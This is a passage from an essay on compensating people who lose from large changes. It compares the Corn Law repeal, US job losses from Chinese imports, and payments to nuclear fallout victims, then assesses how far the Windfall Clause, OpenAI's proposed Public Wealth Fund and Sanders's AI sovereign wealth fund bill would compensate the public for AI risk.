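| Britain as a whole | −0.3% | −0.1% |

In this model, Kaldor's example fails his own test, because the gainers could have repaid only about two-fifths to four-fifths of the losses. The bottom 90% did about 65% of the country's spending, so their gains were worth between 0.2% and 0.4% of the national total, while the richest tenth lost about 0.5% of that total.

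The total is negative because Britain traded enough to move world prices. Buying more foreign grain raised the price of that grain, and exporting more to pay for it lowered the price of British exports. These changes helped foreign farmers and foreign buyers of British cloth, so repeal might pass the compensation test if an analyst also counted people abroad. Irwin and Chepeliev also find that Britain would have gained about 0.6% if it had been too small to affect world prices. They leave out any effect on investment or productivity, so the long-run result could be better than the table suggests.

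On the logarithmic scale used earlier, which treats equal percentage changes as equal, repeal counts as a net gain even without compensation. Nine people in ten gained a little and one in ten lost 1.4%. The uncompensated losers were mostly rich, since the top tenth of earners received 89% of land rents. Full compensation would have taken money from workers who spent most of their income on food. The hundred-person AI project counts as a net loss without compensation, because its losers are poorer than its gainers.

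Some losers were not rich, though. Irwin and Chepeliev cite research showing that small grain farmers emigrated to the United States in large numbers in the early 1850s, and that labourers left the grain-growing districts.

The prime minister, Robert Peel, offered landowners measures to help farming, which he introduced with the words "I will not say to give compensation", according to Hansard, the official report of parliamentary debates. He proposed to cut the duty on wheat at once from 16 shillings a quarter to 4, but to keep a reduced duty until February 1849, which gave farmers three years to adjust. Landowners could borrow public money to drain their fields, but they had to repay it with interest, and Peel insisted that the public should lose nothing. He also wanted to replace 16,000 local highway authorities with about 600, and to stop towns from sending unemployed workers who had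 lived there for five years back to their home parishes for poor relief.

The closest Peel came to paying landowners was his plan to move some local costs to the Treasury. The yearly sums he named for prisoners, prosecutions, medical care for the poor, and workhouse teachers and auditors add up to £341,000. Land earned about a tenth of a national income of roughly £452 million, so a 3% to 4% fall in income from land cost landowners about £1.4 million to £1.8 million a year. The £341,000 was therefore about a fifth to a quarter of their loss, not counting savings from the Treasury taking over the cost of Ireland's rural police. Landowners received only part of this relief, because owners of houses, mines and factories also paid local rates.

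In earlier models by Jeffrey Williamson and Kevin O'Rourke, grain fields are harder to turn into pasture, and repeal lowers farm rents by 9% to 12%. If these models are right, the sums Peel named covered less than a tenth of the loss. All these estimates compare repeal with a Britain that kept the Corn Laws. Actual farm rents rose by about 6% between 1840 and 1850, before adjusting for inflation, so a landlord could have lost from repeal and still collected more rent than before.

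Landowners had great political power, but they could not stop repeal. The Victorian Web records that 241 Conservatives voted against it and only 112 for it, so Peel needed the opposition's votes. According to Hansard, two months after the speech the government had still not introduced the drainage and highway bills, which were part of the help Peel had promised.

### American workers and trade with China

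Between 1991 and 2007, the share of US spending that went to Chinese goods rose from 0.6% to 4.6%. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. Places that made furniture, toys or shoes in 1990 faced much more Chinese competition than places that made goods China hardly exported.

A simple comparison could mislead because Americans may also buy more from China when US demand is growing. Autor and colleagues therefore predicted each zone's exposure from the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. That growth reflects China's increasing ability to produce goods rather than conditions in any American town.

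For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, the share of working-age adults with a job fell by about 0.8 percentage points over ten years, and annual wage and salary income fell by $549 per working-age adult. People who had never been to college lost jobs at more than twice the rate of those who had. Wages also fell by about 0.8% outside manufacturing, probably because laid-off workers looked for jobs there while local businesses had fewer customers.

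Public payments to people in these places rose too. The table gives the yearly increase per resident for the same $1,000 of imports per worker.

| Type of payment | Increase per resident |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits | $18.27 |
| Retirement pensions | $10.00 |
| Disability insurance | $8.40 |
| Income support and food aid | $7.20 |
| Education and training aid | $3.71 |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 |
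| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |
| All payments, including others | $57.73 |

Autor and colleagues estimate that these payments rose by $113 per worker, which is about $79 per working-age adult, or 14% of the $549 each working-age adult lost in wages. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, replaced less than 0.1% of the lost wages. Some of the smaller estimates are imprecise, but even if the programme's true share were much larger, nearly all the loss would remain uncovered.

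Even the 14% includes medical care and pensions, which do not replace a wage. Disability insurance rose by more than thirty times as much as Trade Adjustment Assistance, and about one in ten of those who lost work ended up on it. Recipients have to show that they cannot work, and most stay on it until they retire or die, so it is a poor way to compensate someone who could do another job.

The study compares places with each other, so it can't measure benefits that reached the whole country, such as cheaper goods, which might have helped offset the losses. Autor and colleagues expect the total gains from trade to be positive. If so, the winners could perhaps have compensated these workers, but mostly they didn't. The workers' towns also suffered several kinds of harm at once. Research reviewed by Autor et al. (2021) links import competition to falling house prices, child poverty and deaths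 from drugs and alcohol.

### What Trade Adjustment Assistance achieved

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists the program's goals as easing the transition to new work, compensating injury and reducing political pressure for protection. The program was therefore meant to turn some of the possible compensation into actual compensation.

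Before workers could get help, the Labor Department had to certify that trade had caused their layoffs. Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) explain that certified workers could receive up to three years of training and longer unemployment payments. Older workers who took a lower-paying job could apply for a wage subsidy. A waitress who still had her job would have received nothing.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, measured the programme's effect using differences in how often officials approved petitions. Which official handled a case was close to random, so workers whose case went to a lenient official were more likely to get help for reasons unrelated to their own ability. Directly comparing people who received help with people who didn't would be unreliable, because the two groups may have had different prospects to begin with.

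Using 20 years of earnings records, Hyman estimates that workers who received the programme's training earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years than similar workers who did not, though their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade. The estimate is most informative about borderline cases, where the decision depended on which official made it. It suggests that the programme helped people, and that the more serious problem was how few it reached. In 2007 it spent only about $2 per US resident.

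The programme has been closed to newly displaced workers since 1 July 2022, when a termination clause took effect and the Labor Department stopped certifying new groups. People it had already certified could keep their benefits. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (March 2026) treats the programme as a past policy with lessons for AI, and the principles it recommends include commitment and speed. Commitment is hard to secure because one Congress can promise help in return for support for a reform, and a later one can let the help expire while the reform continues.

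Poor responses to economic disruption may also have fuelled right-wing populism in the United States and other rich countries, according to evidence cited by Equitable Growth. If so, the losers eventually had a large influence on politics, but too late to bargain over the original change.

### People exposed to nuclear fallout

The United States carried out nearly 200 nuclear weapons tests in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1962, according to the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*. Wind carried fallout from the Nevada test site over farms and towns, whose residents became known as downwinders. Tens of thousands of other people mined and processed uranium for the weapons.

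Downwinders sued, but in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the government was immune. Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in October 1990. In it, Congress apologised and acknowledged that the country had exposed people to greater risk of disease for the sake of national security.

The Act set fixed payments of $50,000 for downwinders, $75,000 for on-site test participants and $100,000 for uranium miners. To qualify, most downwinders had to have lived in certain counties of Utah, Nevada or Arizona for at least two years between 1951 and 1958 and later developed a listed cancer. People who had been there throughout the tests of July 1962 could also qualify. Families could claim for relatives who had died.

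Claimants did not have to prove that fallout had caused their cancer. Such proof is usually impossible, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. Suppose that in a county of 10,000 people, 2,000 would have developed a listed cancer anyway and fallout caused 100 more to do so. Nobody can tell which 100, so the government pays all 2,100. At $100,000 each, that costs $210 million, or $2.1 million for every cancer the fallout caused. The 7,900 people who did not develop a listed cancer get nothing, though they were exposed to the same fallout.

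This makes the Act the closest of these cases to compensation for an imposed risk. It falls between two of the policies Nozick described, paying everyone exposed and paying only those harmed. The rule also solves a problem that would arise if AI raised the rate of a common illness or accident without leaving evidence of which cases it caused.

Each patient receives a small sum, however. Jones's calculation prices a 1% risk of death from AI at $100,000 per person, and the Act pays at most about that much to someone who already has cancer.

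### Late payments and missing places

The first Nevada test took place in 1951, and the government began processing compensation claims in 1992. Many of the people it had endangered had died by then, and only their families could receive the money owed to them.

The 1990 Act also left out people who lived near the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945. Congress added uranium mill workers and ore haulers only in 2000. By 2008, the government had approved fewer than half the claims from people at the test sites, according to AllGov's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Program*. The Justice Department's *Awards to Date 02/26/2026* (2026) lists 27,310 approved downwinder claims under the old rules, worth $1.37 billion, and 5,310 refusals.

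The programme lapsed in June 2024 after the House of Representatives failed to vote on a renewal, and nobody could file a new claim until Congress revived it in July 2025. The new law doubled the payment for downwinders to $100,000 and raised the payment for people at the test sites to the same amount. It also extended eligibility to downwinders in New Mexico, Idaho and the rest of Utah, and to people who lived near waste from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. New Mexico residents who lived through the Trinity test first became eligible 80 years after it.

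Even after doubling, the payment to downwinders buys less than it did in 1990. US consumer prices rose about 2.4-fold between 1990 and 2025, so matching the original $50,000 would have taken around $120,000.

The Justice Department's *Awards to Date 08/28/2026* (2026) shows that by late August 2026 officials had approved 9,750 claims under the new law and refused 46, while 41,913 were still waiting. People exposed to Manhattan Project waste had received an average of about $45,000. On 17 November, the Justice Department (2026) announced that awards to newly eligible people had passed $1 billion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion* (2026) reports more than 67,000 claims and more than 14,000 approvals by that date. The deadline for new claims is the end of 2027.

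The 2025 law still excludes some places. ExchangeMonitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* (2026) describes a proposal to fill those gaps and extend the programme by 15 years. Guam is one of the excluded places, and its delegate introduced the bill but cannot vote when the House passes legislation. Missouri, by contrast, had a senator, Josh Hawley, who campaigned for the renewal, and the law covers Missourians exposed to radioactive waste. Political representation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the law also excludes Colorado's downwinders, and Colorado has voting members of Congress.

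### Comparing the three cases

| | Corn Laws | China trade | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main losers | Landowners | Factory workers and their neighbours | Downwinders, miners and people at test sites |
| When help came | Alongside the reform | After people lost work | 28 to 80 years after exposure |
| Who decided | Parliament | Congress and federal agencies | Congress |
| How much it covered | Perhaps a quarter of lost rent | About 14% of lost wages, mostly through general benefits | A fixed sum for listed illnesses |
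| Losers' political power | High, but not enough to stop repeal | Votes, but little say over trade | Low at the time of the tests |

Peel offered the landowners compensation while he still needed votes for his bill. The downwinders had no such leverage, because the government tested the bombs without their agreement and needed nothing from them afterward. This fits the earlier point that people exposed to a risk can bargain best before a project starts. But early bargaining didn't bring the landowners full compensation, and the downwinders eventually won a compensation law despite starting with little power.

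What the losers received seems to have depended little on how much the gainers could pay. Landowners got partial relief after a trade reform whose gains may have been too small to cover their losses. Workers hurt by Chinese imports got little, although economists expected the country to gain overall. The main benefit of the nuclear tests was supposed to be national security, and Congress set the payments without asking what that security was worth in money.

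Three cases are too few to show how often losers go unpaid, especially since we chose them because people still argue about them. Other cases could give a different impression. When Congress abolished tobacco quotas in 2004, for example, it arranged nearly $10 billion in payments to the quota owners and growers. These cases also can't establish that political power determines who gets paid, because the losers differed in wealth, type of harm, country and century as well. And a record of poor compensation does not prove that governments should have rejected the reforms, or that an AI law that included payments would fail.

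Even after the nuclear tests, Congress could apologise, the Treasury could pay and many families still had someone to claim the money, none of which would be possible after an extinction.

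## Judging the proposals to share AI's gains

Researchers, AI companies and politicians have proposed ways to share AI's gains with the public. A defender of AI may cite these proposals as evidence that people exposed to its risks will be compensated. Six questions help distinguish actual payments from promises to pay.

1. Who pays? If the money comes from general taxes, the exposed may be paying part of it themselves.
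2. Who receives it? A donation to good causes may help the exposed, but it doesn't repay any particular person.
3. Does it cover everyone exposed? For a risk of extinction, that means about 8.2 billion people.
4. When does the money arrive? Money for a risk of death has to come early enough for people to use it.
5. Can anyone enforce it? The exposed need a law or contract that still works when the payer changes its mind.
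6. Does the amount follow the risk? A more dangerous system should cost its owners more and bring the exposed more.

A proposal can do badly on these questions and still be good policy, since they test only whether it compensates people for being exposed.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the terms of a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large profits. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas released in April 2026, proposes a Public Wealth Fund. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public half of the largest US AI companies.

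| | Windfall Clause | Public Wealth Fund | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Owners of companies that sign | Owners of companies that donate stock | Owners of all large US AI companies |
| Who receives | Undecided | US citizens | People in the US, and public services |
| Everyone exposed? | Possibly | No | No |
| When | After enormous profits | Undecided | Yearly, if the stock earns income |
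| Enforceable? | Only against companies that sign | Not yet | By law, though Congress controls the payouts |
| Follows the risk? | No | No | No |

### The Windfall Clause

Under the Clause, what a company owes depends on its profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with an income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket.

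| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of those profits the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion ($464 billion). In total it owes $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit. If ten billion people shared the money equally, each would get about $49.

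Smaller profits bring in very little. No company has ever made a profit of $1 trillion in a year. One that did would owe $8.8 billion, or about $1 for each person alive, if the world produced $120 trillion that year.

The pledge is meant to be cheap to sign. For a company with a 1% chance of making the $5 trillion and then owing $488 billion every year, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost today at $649 million, using a discount rate of about 10% a year. That is around 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They think this low cost would also make the pledge lawful, because American courts judge a company's gifts by what managers could expect when they made them. They compare the pledge to stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5 billion,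 which nobody could have known when Facebook granted them.

However, a pledge that costs the company little in expectation is also worth little to the people it might benefit. Spread over eight billion people, $649 million is about 8 cents each. The pledges might be worth more if other companies signed too, and the public may discount the future less steeply than a software company does, but even a hundred times as much would be only about $8 each. A person can also bear the full risk of a project and receive nothing because it fails or makes no profit.

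The Clause has one advantage over national taxes, because its money could cross borders. Of the three proposals, only the Clause might reach the girl in Azerbaijan whom Bostrom and colleagues describe. But O'Keefe and colleagues leave the method of distribution for later work. They suggest the money might pay for retraining, or for useful activities that no market supports, such as community service, and they want whoever distributes it to consider the developers' interests as well as the common good. The girl would have no claim unless the contract named her as someone who could enforce it.

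The paper also raises the concern that companies might escape the pledge through loopholes or creative accounting. For example, a company that spends all its revenue on new computers may report no profit and owe nothing. The paper accepts that taxation might be better overall, but argues that a pledge is easier to achieve because it requires the agreement of individual companies rather than a political majority. That argument would be stronger if companies had agreed, but the paper names no signatory, and no large AI company appears to have announced signing the pledge since then.

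### OpenAI's fund and Trump's idea of a public stake

According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), OpenAI's fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI, including people who own no shares. OpenAI calls its policy ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and had received more than 400 responses to them by June.

OpenAI has also discussed donating some of its stock to the US government to start the fund. The Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, puts the proposed stake at between 1% and 5%. The two sides had not agreed on final terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* adds that the fund would pay citizens directly and that private investors value OpenAI at more than $850 billion.

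A 5% stake in a company valued at $850 billion is worth $42.5 billion, or $125 for each of 340 million US residents. If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, each resident would get about $6. Contributions from the whole industry would bring in more. Sanders estimates that a 50% stake in the largest AI companies is worth $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. A 5% stake in all of them, with the same payout rate, would pay each resident about $100 a year.

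President Trump's idea is vaguer. In June he told reporters that companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, which would become "a partner". *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a critical essay on these plans, quotes an October interview with TIME in which he still said only "I might". Cameron also mentions a newspaper report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately denied any plan to hand over 5%. Nobody has a claim to a share until a company signs an agreement or Congress passes a law.

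### Sanders's bill

Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The shares would go into a fund run by seven commissioners, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners could use the fund's votes to block company decisions they thought would hurt the public.

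Roll Call reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales. A large company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business, and the bill has rules to stop companies from moving abroad to escape the tax. The fund could not sell its shares or bail out AI companies. Each year the bill would authorise Congress to spend 5% of the shares' average market value on payments to the public and on needs such as housing, education and health care. Authorising money is the first step in the American budget process, so a later Congress could decide to pay less or nothing.

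The tax would fall on whoever owned the stock when it took effect. Most of these owners would have gained from AI, but some recent buyers would lose half their shares without having gained anything. Many people who had gained would not be taxed, including founders, on the proceeds of shares they had already sold, and customers who benefit from cheap AI services.

Congress has not acted on the wealth fund bill. According to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, it went to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June, with no sign that it would pass soon. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, according to Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). But Sanders plans to bring back a different bill in January, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The wealth fund bill will lapse when the present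 Congress ends unless it passes first. Even if Sanders revives it and Congress passes it, Trump could veto it.

Sanders's two bills respond to different complaints. The ban would suit people who think nobody has the right to expose them to AI risk, while the fund would suit those who object that a few owners take most of the gains.

### What $1,000 a year would cover

Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. That is about $1,030 for each of 340 million US residents, in line with the "more than $1,000" that Sanders's office promises. It would be about $43 each if shared among everyone in the world. Both amounts would be lower if some of the money went to public services.

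If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a payment of $1,000 a year would compensate for a yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000. The table lists the equivalent risks for smaller payments.

| Source of the money | Each person gets per year | Matching yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund, shared in the US | $1,030 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% of all large AI companies, shared in the US | $103 | 1 in 100,000 |
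| Sanders's fund, shared worldwide | $43 | 1 in 230,000 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone, shared in the US | $6 | 1 in 1.6 million |

People in poorer countries would accept less money for the same risk, because a dollar is worth more to them. If the value per life is a tenth of the American figure, $43 would compensate for a risk of death of about 1 in 23,000. The lower value reflects how little money they have and doesn't mean that their lives are worth less.

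The risks that worry many AI researchers are much larger than any of these. If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, spread evenly over ten years, the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and the matching payment is $10,000, ten times what Sanders's fund would pay.

A defender could fairly reply that the fund would keep paying long after the dangerous period ended, so we can instead compare the risk with the value of the fund itself. Each US resident's share of $7 trillion is about $20,600, which would compensate for a one-time risk of 0.2% (1 in 500). A 1% risk would require a fund of $34 trillion for Americans alone.

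The same payment would also have to cover other losses. A translator who loses $6,000 a year to AI would still be $5,000 short after receiving $1,000, with nothing left for the risk to her life. A neighbour whose job is safe would get the same $1,000. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has a proposal more closely tied to lost work. In an essay quoted by Roll Call, he says that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support, which taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could finance. That would help the translator, but it wouldn't compensate her for the risk of death.

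### Where the dividend would come from

The bill's fund could not sell shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from AI companies' dividends. A company normally pays the same dividend on every share, so to give the fund $350 billion, the companies would also have to pay $350 billion to the private owners of the other half, or $700 billion altogether.

Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies don't make a profit. Cameron points out that technology companies usually reinvest their profits, and that a 5% dividend is about ten times what technology stocks typically pay. At a tenth of the promised rate, each US resident would get about $100 a year instead of $1,000.

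Cameron goes too far in concluding that a government cannot keep using its shares both to regulate AI companies and to raise money. Cameron reasons that the government has to sell the shares to get the money, but a mature company can pay dividends for decades while its owners keep their votes. Cameron concedes that the government might force AI companies to pay dividends, though this would slow their growth. The more convincing objection is to the $7 trillion figure, because investors would pay less for a company after the government had taken half of it with the stated aim of being able to slow it down. The $1,000 depends on the companies keeping their present value and starting to pay unusually large dividends, which is unlikely if the commissioners use their votes as Sanders hopes.

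Sanders's office says that if the companies lose value, they will bear the losses and the federal government will not. The government would indeed have paid nothing for its shares, but the people who depend on the dividend would receive less, perhaps just when they had lost their jobs to AI or it had turned out to be more dangerous than they expected.

### Payments made for other reasons

The main argument for public ownership from Sanders's Senate office is that AI companies built their systems from humanity's collective knowledge and the work of tens of millions of creative people. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise treats a share of the profits as compensation for the labour and creativity behind AI, but leaves open whether and how people should receive more as a system continues to produce value after training. OpenAI's reason, by contrast, is that it wants ordinary people to share in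 economic growth.

Neither reason depends on AI being dangerous. Even if AI were perfectly safe, the public could ask for a return on its knowledge or a share of the growth. If a company trained a dangerous system without using anyone's writing or pictures, it would owe the public nothing for knowledge, but the people it endangered would still have the same complaint.

Of the three proposals, only The Windfall Clause mentions exposure to risk as a reason for sharing. It argues mostly from lost jobs, inequality, social stability and good norms among developers, but its conclusion also says it would be highly undesirable for a few companies to keep the windfall, partly because humanity "will have borne the risk". It doesn't use that risk to set how much companies should share.

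A payment made for one reason can compensate for a different loss, but the same money can't be counted twice. Suppose a company trains its AI on a novelist's books, for which a fair fee would be $600, and also exposes her to a risk that she would accept for $1,000. If it sends her $1,000, she is $600 short, whether the company calls the money a royalty, a dividend or compensation. The label doesn't matter because a compensating variation depends only on how well off she is. A defender of AI can therefore count a dividend towards the risk, as long as the sum also includes every other loss that AI causes her.

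A share of growth is easier to count as compensation for the risk, because it may not be owed for anything else. If OpenAI gave the public stock out of generosity, its full value could go towards making people as well off as they would have been without AI. But a gift doesn't automatically settle a debt. If you owe a friend $100 and give her a $100 birthday present, you still owe her the money unless you both understood the present as repayment.

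After an accident, a company might argue in court that the public fund had already paid the victims for the danger. A law that creates such a fund should state whether people who take the dividend give up any later claim. If they do, they should know how large a risk they are being asked to accept, and $6 or even $1,000 a year would seem too little for some of the risks that experts consider plausible. If they keep their claims, the fund can still be worth having, but developers shouldn't treat it as a settlement.

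Sanders's argument from knowledge also supports paying more people than his bill covers. If AI depends on the knowledge of all humanity, writers in Lagos and programmers in Warsaw have the same kind of claim as Americans. Paying everyone in the world would cut the dividend from $1,030 to $43. Sanders can answer that Congress represents Americans and that national funds such as Norway's pay for the needs of their own countries. That reasonably explains what a national legislature will do, but it leaves out most of the people exposed to AI risk and most of the people whose knowledge AI depends on.

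### Would a public stake speed up development?

Some critics fear that a government with a stake in AI companies would be less willing to restrain them. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a government shareholder would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion and would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Kimball's *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026) objects that Sanders's plan would combine government control of these companies with an incentive to make sure they never fail.

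This is a serious objection to using a stake as compensation for risk, because the payment could increase the danger it is meant to compensate for. Suppose Sanders's fund is paying the full 5%, and regulators delay a new AI system to allow more safety tests. If the delay lowers the value of AI companies by 10%, the fund loses $700 billion and each US resident's annual payment falls by about $100. Voters would notice the smaller payment at once, but might never learn that the tests had prevented a disaster.

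Sanders replies that his bill gives the public votes as well as money. Roll Call reports that he wants to go further than Altman by giving people the ability to "say no" to harmful developments. The ban on using the fund for bailouts partly answers Kimball, though a later Congress could still rescue a company with other money. The president would nominate the commissioners who held the votes, and a president who wanted faster development could look for nominees who agreed. The public's ability to say no would therefore depend on elections and on the list that Congress supplied.

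Governments also restrict industries that bring them money. Many tax cigarettes heavily but still ban cigarette advertising. The US government already has an interest in AI profits, since it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. For a profitable company that pays the full rate, a 5% stake would raise the government's claim on each dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25 cents. That seems unlikely to transform its attitude to safety. A 50% stake would raise the claim to about 60 cents. The objection is therefore much stronger against Sanders's bill than against OpenAI's offer, unless the votes that come with the larger stake restrain the companies.

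Supporters of public ownership could also argue that it would improve decisions about risk. A founder with $10 billion of stock would lose $1 billion from the delay described above. An ordinary American would lose $100 a year. If her life is valued at $10 million, she should accept that loss if the tests cut her yearly risk of death by more than about 1 in 100,000. She has more reason than the founder to want the tests, because she faces the same danger but would lose far less money.

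The argument works only for people who get the dividend. US residents would receive all of it but are about 4% of the people human extinction would kill. If the commissioners weighed Americans' dividends against only the risk to Americans, they would ignore the risk to the other 96%, who would receive no dividend.
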